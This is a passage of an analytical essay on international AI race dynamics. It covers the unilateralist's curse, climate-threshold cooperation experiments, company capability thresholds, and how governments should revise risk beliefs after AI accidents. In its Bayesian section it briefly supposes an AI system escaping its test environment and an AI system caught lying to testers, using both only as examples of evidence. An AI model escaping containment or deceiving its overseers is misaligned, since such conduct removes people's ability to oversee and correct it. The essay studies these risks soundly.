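Someone with no stake in either side should make these comparisons. In Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University attributes Amodei's position partly to competition from cheaper Chinese models. The newspaper is hardly neutral either, but a company does stand to gain if it convinces its government that its rivals are dangerous.

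### The unilateralist's curse

Tan equates the saviour premium with the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the step's value with some random error, so a harmful step goes ahead if even one person overestimates it badly enough. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and one landowner who thought a few would do little harm did so.

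If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging the step safe, the chance that at least one takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each actor independently has a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 19 per cent for two actors, 41 per cent for five and 88 per cent for twenty. The group in the model goes wrong because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though no member is selfish or biased towards action.

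Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. One of several ways they describe is to share evidence and arguments before deciding, but this may not end the disagreement, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous.

Another is for each person to ask what it would mean if their own choice settled the matter. It would mean that nobody else is willing to act, probably because the others have seen reasons against it. In one of the paper's examples, the values of possible steps and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. With two people, each should then act only on a step that seems worth at least 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1.

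The remaining approach is to keep one's own opinion but defer to the group on whether to act. People can follow existing institutions, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. If the five actors above voted, the chance of a wrong decision would fall from 41 per cent to just under 1 per cent. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

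National laws help less against a danger that crosses borders. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to their own government, the government that views a risky step most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

### Objections to the curse and its remedies

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, objects that the curse applies only to people who act on their first impressions. Suppose 15 equally well-informed people each judge a step correctly three times out of four. If the step is harmful and they follow their impressions, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of them takes it. In the post's equilibrium, each person acts on a favourable impression only about 15 per cent of the time, which by its formulas lowers the risk to about 43 per cent. A majority vote would lower it to about 2 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this kind of reasoning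 but doubt that many people can manage it.

Another forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, appeals to history. Bostrom and colleagues accept that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going. But they suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little recklessness helped.

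In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas add that deference could strengthen groups that are already too powerful. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily has made a related complaint about the American proposal to slow down, comparing the companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

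Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks existing institutions often solve the problem. A drug researcher can send a promising but doubtful molecule forward because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

### Why the saviour premium is a different problem

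Independent errors alone can produce the curse. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it, whereas Tan's result depends entirely on who takes it. If a state correctly puts its own chance of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.6, nobody has made an error and the curse disappears, but the saviour premium remains. The curse occurs without the premium if several states all consider themselves equally safe but misjudge the danger independently.

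The actors also have different reasons. Someone under the curse acts because acting seems better than leaving things alone, while Tan's state may expect deployment to be a disaster on average and deploy only because it expects worse from its rival. A shared tendency to overrate one's own safety differs from both. The 2013 draft treats such optimism as a bias that raises the risk of harmful action but is unrelated to the curse.

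The two problems can occur together. If states misjudge their own safety by different amounts, the most overconfident state has the lowest bar for deployment, all else equal, and is likely to deploy first. Sharing test results could correct that error, but it would not remove a premium based on a real difference.

### Who is left when the worried leave

The people building AI may also become less worried on average without anyone changing their mind. Bostrom and colleagues describe a version of this in voting, where a vote among those able to take a step leaves out people who never developed the ability because they judged the step harmful.

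Suppose five companies put the chance of catastrophe at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent, an average of about 15. If the two most worried companies stop building, the average among the rest falls to about 6. A government that takes advice only from companies still in the race would conclude that experts had become less worried, although no new evidence had appeared.

Individual researchers leave too. OpenAI disbanded a team devoted to controlling superintelligent AI in May 2024, after the team's leaders resigned. Mok (2026) reports in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. But some worried researchers stay. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according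 to ETV Bharat.

Those who stay in the race can argue that someone less worried would take their place. This may well be true of a single researcher, whose departure would hardly slow the work. The argument is weaker for a company or a state, because its presence also gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

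## When nobody knows where the catastrophe threshold lies

No government knows at what capability AI would become catastrophic. Economists who study climate treaties have a similar problem, because nobody knows how much warming would make the polar ice sheets collapse. Barrett (2013) concludes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that countries can easily agree to avoid a catastrophe if they know where the threshold lies and if staying clear of it costs little compared with the loss, but that cooperation normally collapses if they are unsure where the threshold lies.

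### Why a known threshold holds a group together

In the climate games, the threshold is the total effort a group must make to prevent the catastrophe. In an invented example, ten countries can each buy units of safety at 1 apiece, and each loses 20 if the catastrophe happens. Everyone knows that 50 units in total will prevent it.

If each country pays for five units, the group is just safe. A country that withholds any of its units saves at most 5 but suffers a loss of 20, so nobody wants to cheat. In Barrett's phrase, nature herself enforces the agreement. Nobody paying is also a stable outcome, because one country acting alone would have to spend 50 to avoid a loss of 20. This is a coordination game, so a treaty only has to specify which outcome the countries should aim for.

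Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. Each extra unit costs the country that pays for it 1 and lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 0.2 to that country and 2 to all ten countries together. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does best by paying nothing, whatever the others do, so the catastrophe is certain. If each paid for ten units, all would be safe, and each would spend half of what the catastrophe would cost it.

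The last unit needed to reach a known threshold determines whether the catastrophe happens, but when the threshold is unknown, each unit only lowers the chance of catastrophe. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of *w* levels, a unit within that range is worth 20/*w* to the country that pays for it. Since a unit costs 1, an agreement to remove all the risk is stable only if *w* is 20 or less. For example, countries that knew the threshold lay between 46 and 55 (*w* = 10) could keep an agreement to pay for 55 units.

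Even this case is favourable, because equal odds with a firm upper limit give countries a definite point at which they are completely safe, and they can coordinate on that point. If the odds tail off gradually instead, there is no such point. Barrett finds that it makes little difference whether the tails are thin or fat.

### Doubt about the size of the loss

Uncertainty about the damage has a much weaker effect. If the loss in the example is equally likely to be 10 or 30, each country expects to lose 20 and every calculation above stays the same. This assumes that countries care only about the average loss.

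Whether a country pays for safety depends on the size of the average loss. If the average loss is 200 instead of 20, a unit that removes one percentage point of risk is worth 2 to the country that buys it. Each country would then pay even if no other did, although the threshold could still be anywhere from 1 to 100.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the probability of ever larger catastrophes does not fall fast enough, the expected benefit of cutting emissions is infinite. Barrett points out that under Weitzman's assumptions countries would not need a treaty, because each would put its economy on a war footing on its own. Barrett avoids this conclusion by assuming that harm grows only in proportion to the loss. In support, he cites Kenneth Arrow's objection that Weitzman's approach implies an infinite value for a single human life, which is inconsistent with how people behave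 in everyday life.

### What groups did in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of a game. The instructions did not mention the climate.

Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and give them to the group. Each chip contributed earned every member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost money. In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the other versions, the loss was uncertain (between €10 and €20), the threshold was uncertain (between 100 and 200 chips), or both were. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values at the end.

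Before choosing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. Eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe when they knew both the threshold and the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, a single student gave far less than promised. All ten groups avoided the catastrophe when only the loss was uncertain.

When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the catastrophe, and 16 of them gave too little to have any chance of avoiding it. On average, groups that were unsure only about the threshold proposed 166 chips, more than groups that knew the threshold, but gave 77, about half as much as those groups gave.

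Those 77 chips were still more than people give when there is no threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, report an average of 49 chips in a game where contributions brought the usual €0.05 each and no catastrophe was possible. The risk of a catastrophe at an unknown point therefore raised contributions, but not nearly enough.

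### How much uncertainty is too much

The rule from the invented example gives an exact prediction for this game. A student who cheats by withholding a €1 chip saves €0.95, because withholding it also loses €0.05. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, withholding the chip raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*. Cheating therefore pays on average once the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

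Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared ranges on either side of that line. Their experiment involved 500 students, again with ten groups of ten in each version.

| Where the threshold could be | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
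| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | none | 18% |

In the second row, the six groups that did not make escape certain still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. In the third row, no group escaped, although the range was only five chips wider at each end. The prediction was largely accurate, but its sharpness may be partly due to the game, in which every student knew the exact odds and the exact cost of a chip, and the range had definite limits.

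The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups. In that case, the experiment adds three new versions of the game but does not independently confirm the earlier finding.

### When more uncertainty raises contributions

When uncertainty about the threshold stays within the dividing line, it can lead people to contribute more. The ten hypothetical countries together contribute 50 units when they know the threshold and 55 when they know only that it lies between 46 and 55, because they want to cover the whole range.

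McBride (2010), in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, studies this effect in groups of five. Each person either keeps a token or spends it, and everyone receives a benefit if enough people spend. A person should spend if the chance that their token will be decisive is at least as large as the token's cost divided by the value of the benefit.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be one, two, three, four or five tokens. If everyone else spends, the last token has a one in five chance of being decisive. When the benefit is worth six tokens, a one in six chance is enough to justify spending, so all five should spend, compared with three when they know the threshold is three. When the benefit is worth only three tokens, the chance would have to be at least one in three, so nobody should spend.

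Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed this pattern only weakly. In the later rounds, making the threshold uncertain, anywhere from one to five instead of exactly three, lowered average spending from 2.67 to 2.30 tokens per group when the benefit was worth three and raised it from 3.43 to 3.56 when the benefit was worth six. In seven sessions, the threshold's range changed halfway through, and spending moved in the predicted direction in four of them.

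As the theory assumes, the students spent their token more often when they saw a higher chance that it would be decisive. McBride calculated that chance from what each student expected the others to do. But many also spent their token when the chance was too low to justify the cost. People's willingness to contribute doesn't drop as easily as the formula implies, which may be why contributions in Magdeburg never fell to zero.

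### When even the odds are unknown

Nobody knows the odds of catastrophe for the climate or for AI. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment without known odds. They put 180 students into groups of six, gave each student €40 and let them pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

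Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. Another ten knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 amounts from €0 to €240. For the last ten, a student in another room had decided how likely each amount was, without knowing what the task was for, and nobody in the groups knew those probabilities. Economists call this third situation ambiguity.

Groups that knew the threshold paid in €121 on average, those that knew only the odds of where it lay paid in €101, and those that did not know the odds paid in €83. All ten groups that knew the threshold reached €120, compared with two that knew only the odds and none that knew neither. The gap between €101 and €83 is no longer statistically significant once Dannenberg and colleagues account for how each group began, so their description of ambiguity as particularly harmful goes further than their evidence.

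Under ambiguity, groups that paid in more in the first round also paid in more later, while the targets they had proposed predicted very little. Forty per cent of the students facing ambiguity said they had given less than they first planned because others gave little, compared with 3 per cent of those who knew the threshold. When states do not know the odds, an early, costly step may therefore persuade others more than an ambitious declaration.

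The groups that knew the odds gave €101, almost exactly the €100 that was best for the group as a whole, so this should not count as a failure to cooperate. The students accepted a large risk because removing it could have required all €240, which would have left them with nothing to protect. In the Magdeburg game, by contrast, the best total was 200 chips, so the groups that gave 77 did fail to cooperate.

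### Whether an early warning helps

Scientists may be able to narrow the range as a threshold approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) studied this situation in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They had 240 people at the University of Western Australia play a game much like the last one, with ten groups of six in each version and stakes in dollars.

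At first, three sets of groups knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth of the ten rounds, two sets received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| What the groups knew | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | $109 | 38% |
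| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | $124 | 61% |

The wide warning had no measurable effect. After the narrow warning, groups gave significantly more in the second half than groups that had received no warning, but the increase in their chance of escape, from 42 to 61 per cent, was not statistically significant. With only ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

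Even after the narrow warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. A total of $132 would have made them completely safe, and each player would have paid only $2 more than an equal share of $120, but two groups out of ten reached it. People who hear that danger begins "at about 120" may treat 120 as the safe amount, although in this game that total left an even chance of disaster.

### What carries over to AI

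Everyone in these experiments faced the same odds or was equally ignorant of them. But states hold different beliefs about the odds, and their disagreement can damage cooperation even when each is sure of its own belief.

If the ten invented countries all think the threshold is equally likely to be 50 or 80 units, an agreement to pay for 80, or 8 each, is stable. This is because a country that paid nothing would save 8 but accept an even chance of losing 20.

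Now suppose five sceptical countries are sure the threshold is 50, five worried ones are sure it is 80, and each knows what the others think. The average belief has not changed, but the two camps no longer both pay in any stable outcome. If the total is 80, each sceptical country thinks that is more than enough and stops paying. If the total is 50, the worried countries think their money is wasted and stop paying. In a stable outcome, either the worried countries pay for all 80 units, the sceptical ones pay for all 50, or nobody pays.

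Here an agreement would be easier if both camps became less certain. A scientific panel would help if it persuaded both camps to take both figures seriously, even though it could not say which was right. But if the panel persuaded them that the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 100, it would bring back the original problem. Research can reduce the doubt that states share without reducing the differences between them, or the reverse.

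The threshold for AI also moves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it rises as safety research advances, so an estimate of it goes out of date. The warnings in the Australian experiment described a threshold that would stay fixed until the end of the game, but a warning about AI that is accurate when issued might, a year later, be too pessimistic, or too optimistic about some new use of the system.

A state that skimps on safety may also overtake its rival, whereas a student who withheld a chip only saved a euro. Suppose each unit of safety costs a country 1 in money and also gives up an advantage worth 3. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20, the widest range of possible threshold positions that still allows a stable agreement shrinks from 20 to 5.

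However, the loss from an AI catastrophe might be much larger relative to the price of safety. If the loss were 2,000 instead of 20, the limit would be 500 positions. The climate experiments therefore show what to expect from states that see the loss as moderate and the price of safety as high, which is likely to describe a sceptical government but not a very worried one. They do not show that states must locate the threshold before they can cooperate on AI.

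The AI problem is also harder because a single system beyond the threshold may be enough to cause a catastrophe, as in Polborn's model, where the least cautious player determines the danger for everyone. In the climate games, contributions add up, so one country can make up for another's shortfall.

If fear of an uncertain threshold cannot restrain states, they can agree on other penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stay outside it. A country that would lose more from these restrictions than it gains by free-riding will want to join as long as others do. States could apply such a penalty at any level of AI capability that both sides could check, whether or not a catastrophe becomes likely at that level.

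### The danger levels that companies define

The closest thing to a catastrophe threshold today is the set of capability thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a system has High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies these levels to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, High means roughly the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

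Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels identify the threats that need the strictest precautions. In April 2026, the laboratory added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a system that reaches one of these lower levels triggers an assessment and proportionate precautions before the risk becomes critical. Both companies use the term "critical", but each defines it for itself.

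The companies also rely on judgement to decide when a system has reached a level. Google DeepMind combines early-warning tests with a broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's policy shares some of these elements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those whose policies cover how often to test a model and how to draw out its full abilities.

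It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, as a case from August 2026 shows. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still cited only "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, the company classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

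OpenAI took the unfavourable end of the range seriously by saying so when it could not rule the level out, which most of the Australian groups failed to do. But it was applying its own definition to its own model, and a rival government has no particular reason to accept the definition or OpenAI's assessment.

Official thresholds are easier to check but are a weaker guide to danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in what they can do and how well their makers have secured them.

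These lines mark where a company or a regulator starts to take extra precautions, and whoever set them can move them. They are not catastrophe thresholds in the sense of the climate games. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework when it revised the levels, and Google DeepMind has sharpened its definitions. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to identify the two-degree limit because a limit chosen by politicians would not have been credible. Limits chosen by the companies in the race face the same objection, and a sceptical state can dismiss them as a competitor's opinion.

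## How evidence and accidents revise beliefs about the danger

A government that dismisses a company's danger levels may still change its mind after an accident. How far it should change its mind depends on what it believed beforehand and on how surprising the accident would be if AI were safe.

### What one accident does to two beliefs

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The probability someone gives a claim before seeing new evidence is their prior. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is

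new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, a sceptical state thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that racing to build advanced AI will end in catastrophe, and a worried state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance. Then an AI system causes a serious accident. Both states think such an accident had a 50 per cent chance of happening by now if racing will end in catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance if it won't, so the likelihood ratio is 5. The table also shows the effect of further accidents of the same kind.

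| Accidents so far | Sceptical state | Worried state | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 68% | 63 |
| 2 | 20.2% | 91% | 71 |
| 3 | 56% | 98% | 42 |
| 4 | 86% | 99.6% | 13 |

The first accident more than doubles the gap in percentage points between the two states' estimates, although both learn the same thing from it. Each accident multiplies both states' odds by the same factor, so the worried state's odds are 42 times the sceptic's in every row. The percentage-point gap starts to shrink only with the third accident, when the worried state is so close to certain that its estimate can hardly rise further.

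Suppose each state changes its policy when its estimate of the danger reaches 20 per cent, which would be the right threshold in the RAND game if the gain from racing is 16 and the loss from a catastrophe is 80. The first accident changes both states' estimates a good deal but not their policies, because the worried state was already above 20 per cent and the sceptic is still well below it. A second accident moves the sceptic just above 20 per cent, but only if it is independent evidence. If the same fault caused both accidents, the second is weaker evidence than the first, and the sceptic keeps its policy.

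A period without accidents is also evidence. If no accident had happened by the same date, the sceptic's estimate of the danger would have fallen from 1 to 0.6 per cent and the worried state's from 30 to 19 per cent, which is low enough for that state to change its policy.

### Why a lucky escape can reassure people

Many alarming events end without a disaster. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) define a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. On PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, they give the example of a house that survives a mudslide because of where some trees happened to stand. The owner can conclude that the slope is dangerous or that the house is safe.

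People often find near misses reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers count them as successes and so feel safer. According to Vice, engineers had found damaged seals after earlier launches before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, but the damage had never been bad enough to cause a catastrophe. NASA managers had known since 1977 that the seals performed poorly in the cold.

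*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports an experiment about a hurricane threat. Participants who heard about an earlier near miss that had done no harm were less likely to protect themselves than those who heard nothing. A near miss with obvious bad consequences did not have this effect. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic but did not change their general appetite for risk.

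It isn't always a mistake to take comfort from a harmless ending. Suppose the worried state hears that an AI system got out of its test environment and did no damage. As before, such an escape is five times as probable if the claim about racing is true. But half of all escapes would end harmlessly if the claim is true, and 95 per cent if it is false, so the ending is mildly reassuring. The likelihood ratio for the whole event is

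5 × (0.5/0.95) = 2.6,

and the state should go from 30 to 53 per cent. If it considers only the ending, it uses 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 and drops to 18 per cent. The same event then takes it below the level at which it changes policy, when it ought to have become more worried.

People also make the opposite error. AIHA, an American association of workplace-health specialists, says safety professionals are prone to a version of the gambler's fallacy in which they believe a run of near misses means an accident is overdue.

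An organisation also has to notice its near misses before it can learn from them. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Peter Madsen's study of anomalies on two decades of unmanned NASA flights. NASA was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was weak. If AI laboratories behave the same way, a race will lead them to report fewer near misses even as more occur.

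### When the same event drives views apart

So far both states have revised their beliefs in the same direction. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) proves that this must happen whenever two people agree on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. For their beliefs to move in opposite directions, some factor besides the truth of the claim must affect the evidence, and they must disagree about that factor.

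People may disagree about how often things go wrong in a safe system. In a 1991 experiment by Plous, reanalysed by Jern and colleagues, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical descriptions of a real breakdown that had been safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents that it is unsafe.

Plous blamed biased thinking. Jern and colleagues offer another explanation, in which supporters expect breakdowns even in a safe plant and opponents regard any breakdown as a sign of danger. In the formula for the escaped AI system, someone who thinks escapes are equally common whether or not AI is dangerous replaces the 5 with a 1, so only the harmless ending affects their belief, and it reassures them. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment cannot rule out this kind of reasoning, not that Plous's participants actually used it.

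People who know the same facts can also disagree because some of them distrust the source. Levi and Holder (1988), in *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, surveyed 289 undergraduates near a nuclear plant. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were equally knowledgeable about it, but supporters trusted what government and industry officials told them more than opponents did.

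A little distrust greatly weakens a report. Suppose a laboratory's accident report would have a likelihood ratio of 5 if the government fully trusted the laboratory. If the government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the laboratory would have raised the alarm whatever the truth, the ratio falls to 2.9. At 50 per cent it falls to 1.4, and a sceptical government would need eleven such reports from separate sources, instead of two fully trusted ones, to raise its estimate of the probability of danger from 1 to 20 per cent.

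Distrust can even lead people to revise their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same mixed evidence. Jern and colleagues discuss a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other finding that it does not. Each group became surer of its original view about whether the death penalty deters crime.

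In one of Jern and colleagues' explanations, Alice is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters crime and Bob is 80 per cent sure that it does not. Each also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that most experts disagree with them. Both assume that nine studies in ten reach the correct answer when expert opinion is right, but that studies split evenly when it is wrong, because researchers lean towards what they already believe. Two conflicting studies therefore suggest to both that the experts are wrong, and Alice and Bob each become 88 per cent sure of their original view. A government that thinks most AI researchers exaggerate the danger and one that thinks most of them play it down could likewise each become surer of its own view after reading the same two conflicting safety reports.

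The same evidence may worry one state and reassure another if they have different theories of where the danger comes from. Suppose two states, North and South, learn that testers have caught an AI system lying. North had doubted that AI systems would deceive their makers, so it becomes more worried. South had always assumed that they would and feared only that nobody would notice, so it is reassured.

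An event may also be strong evidence under one theory and no evidence under another. The Forecasting Research Institute scores possible events by how much they would change a forecaster's estimate of AI risk. In its example, an imaginary forecaster named Eve puts the risk of doom at 3 per cent. If a cyberattack killed or injured at least a hundred people before 2030, her estimate would still be 3 per cent, so the event scores zero for her.

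Jern and colleagues ran simulations to find out how often correct reasoning makes people's beliefs diverge. They chose the probabilities at random, in situations where divergence was possible, and views diverged in 4.8 to 11.7 per cent of cases. Two governments that reason well should therefore usually revise their beliefs in the same direction. If they diverge after almost every event, different background beliefs are unlikely to explain it.

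A deeper objection, from Dorst's *Rational Polarization*, is that standard Bayesian reasoning requires your current estimate to equal the probability-weighted average of your possible later estimates. The sceptical state above sees a 10.4 per cent chance of an accident, which would raise its estimate to 4.8 per cent, and an 89.6 per cent chance of a quiet period, which would lower it to 0.56 per cent. The weighted average is 1 per cent, its current estimate. A state breaks this rule if it can predict that the coming year will leave it more sceptical whatever happens. Dorst thinks that real people do polarise predictably and may still be rational, but his argument requires giving up the standard rules.

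A government that takes a contained accident as proof that the safeguards work should be able to name a result that would have counted against them.

### How much a safe record should reassure

Advanced AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, which is some evidence that it is not dangerous. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a catastrophe would have been by now if AI were dangerous. Suppose the worried state puts the probability that AI is dangerous at 30 per cent, and believes that dangerous AI would bring a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Ten years without a catastrophe should lower its estimate to 13 per cent. If it expects only a 2 per cent chance each year, the same ten years should lower its estimate to 26 per cent.

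Rare disasters are hard to rule out by experience. As a rule of thumb, *n* uses of a system without a disaster rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a risk greater than 3/*n* per use. A thousand harmless uses therefore show that the risk per use is probably below 0.3 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.01 per cent would take 30,000 harmless uses.

A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety when the catastrophe would kill everyone. No government would survive human extinction to remember it, so the absence of such a memory is no evidence that extinction is unlikely. AIHA makes a similar point about workplaces, where no current employee has died in an accident, so everyone's own experience is reassuring.

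The record of today's systems is also weak evidence about more capable ones. On the scale introduced at the beginning, today's best system scores 100. If one state puts the catastrophe threshold at 150 and another puts it at 200, both expect that system to be harmless, so a safe record of any length has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favors neither estimate.

Building more capable systems safely provides evidence about the danger, but that evidence can lower a state's overall estimate of danger while raising its estimate of the risk from the next step. Suppose a state sees an even chance that there is a danger threshold between capability levels 100 and 200, with every position equally likely. If crossing the threshold would be obvious at once, the state's beliefs change as follows.

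| Highest level reached safely | Chance of a threshold below 200 | Chance that the next 10 points cross it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5% |
| 140 | 38% | 6.3% |
| 180 | 17% | 8.3% |

Once the state reaches 180 without crossing a threshold, it is right to doubt that there is one below 200. But if there is one, it must lie between 180 and 200, so the next step is more dangerous than any before it. A state that thought low thresholds much more likely than high ones would instead find each step safer than the one before.

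This reasoning also assumes that precautions stay the same. The catastrophe threshold depends on the safety measures in place, so a good record under strict precautions does not show that a state can relax them. Households make a related mistake about natural hazards. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research finding that California residents who suffered little damage in the Loma Prieta earthquake tended to expect little harm from later threats too.

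### Whether arguments and events change minds

Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people must agree if they start with the same prior and their estimates are common knowledge. Bostrom and colleagues cite this proof but doubt that it helps much in practice, partly because people start with different priors, as the sceptical and worried states do.

Forecasting tournaments have tested whether argument can produce the agreement the theorem predicts. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together about 170 people. Roughly half were experts on the risks in question, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type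 and revised them. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and forecasting. They rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy, but the experts and superforecasters still disagreed substantially.

The institute then ran a smaller project on AI alone, described in its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, 22 people with opposing views worked together to examine their disagreement. The concerned group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presents the work as a study of the limits of such collaboration. Moving the sceptics to 20 per cent would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208, equivalent to four accidents like the one in the opening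 example.

Scholars in other fields report mixed results from working with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of them said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said that nobody's had, and 41 per cent gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory, but many thought they understood the problem better.

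People new to the subject are easier to persuade. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the talk, and Kestin put counterarguments to him on stage. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded.

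| How much people already knew | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | none | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | none | 20% | −4 points |

The rise in the median answer from 50 to 70 per cent overstates the effect, because people chose between broad ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people did not change their answer. The fall among experts comes from two people. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

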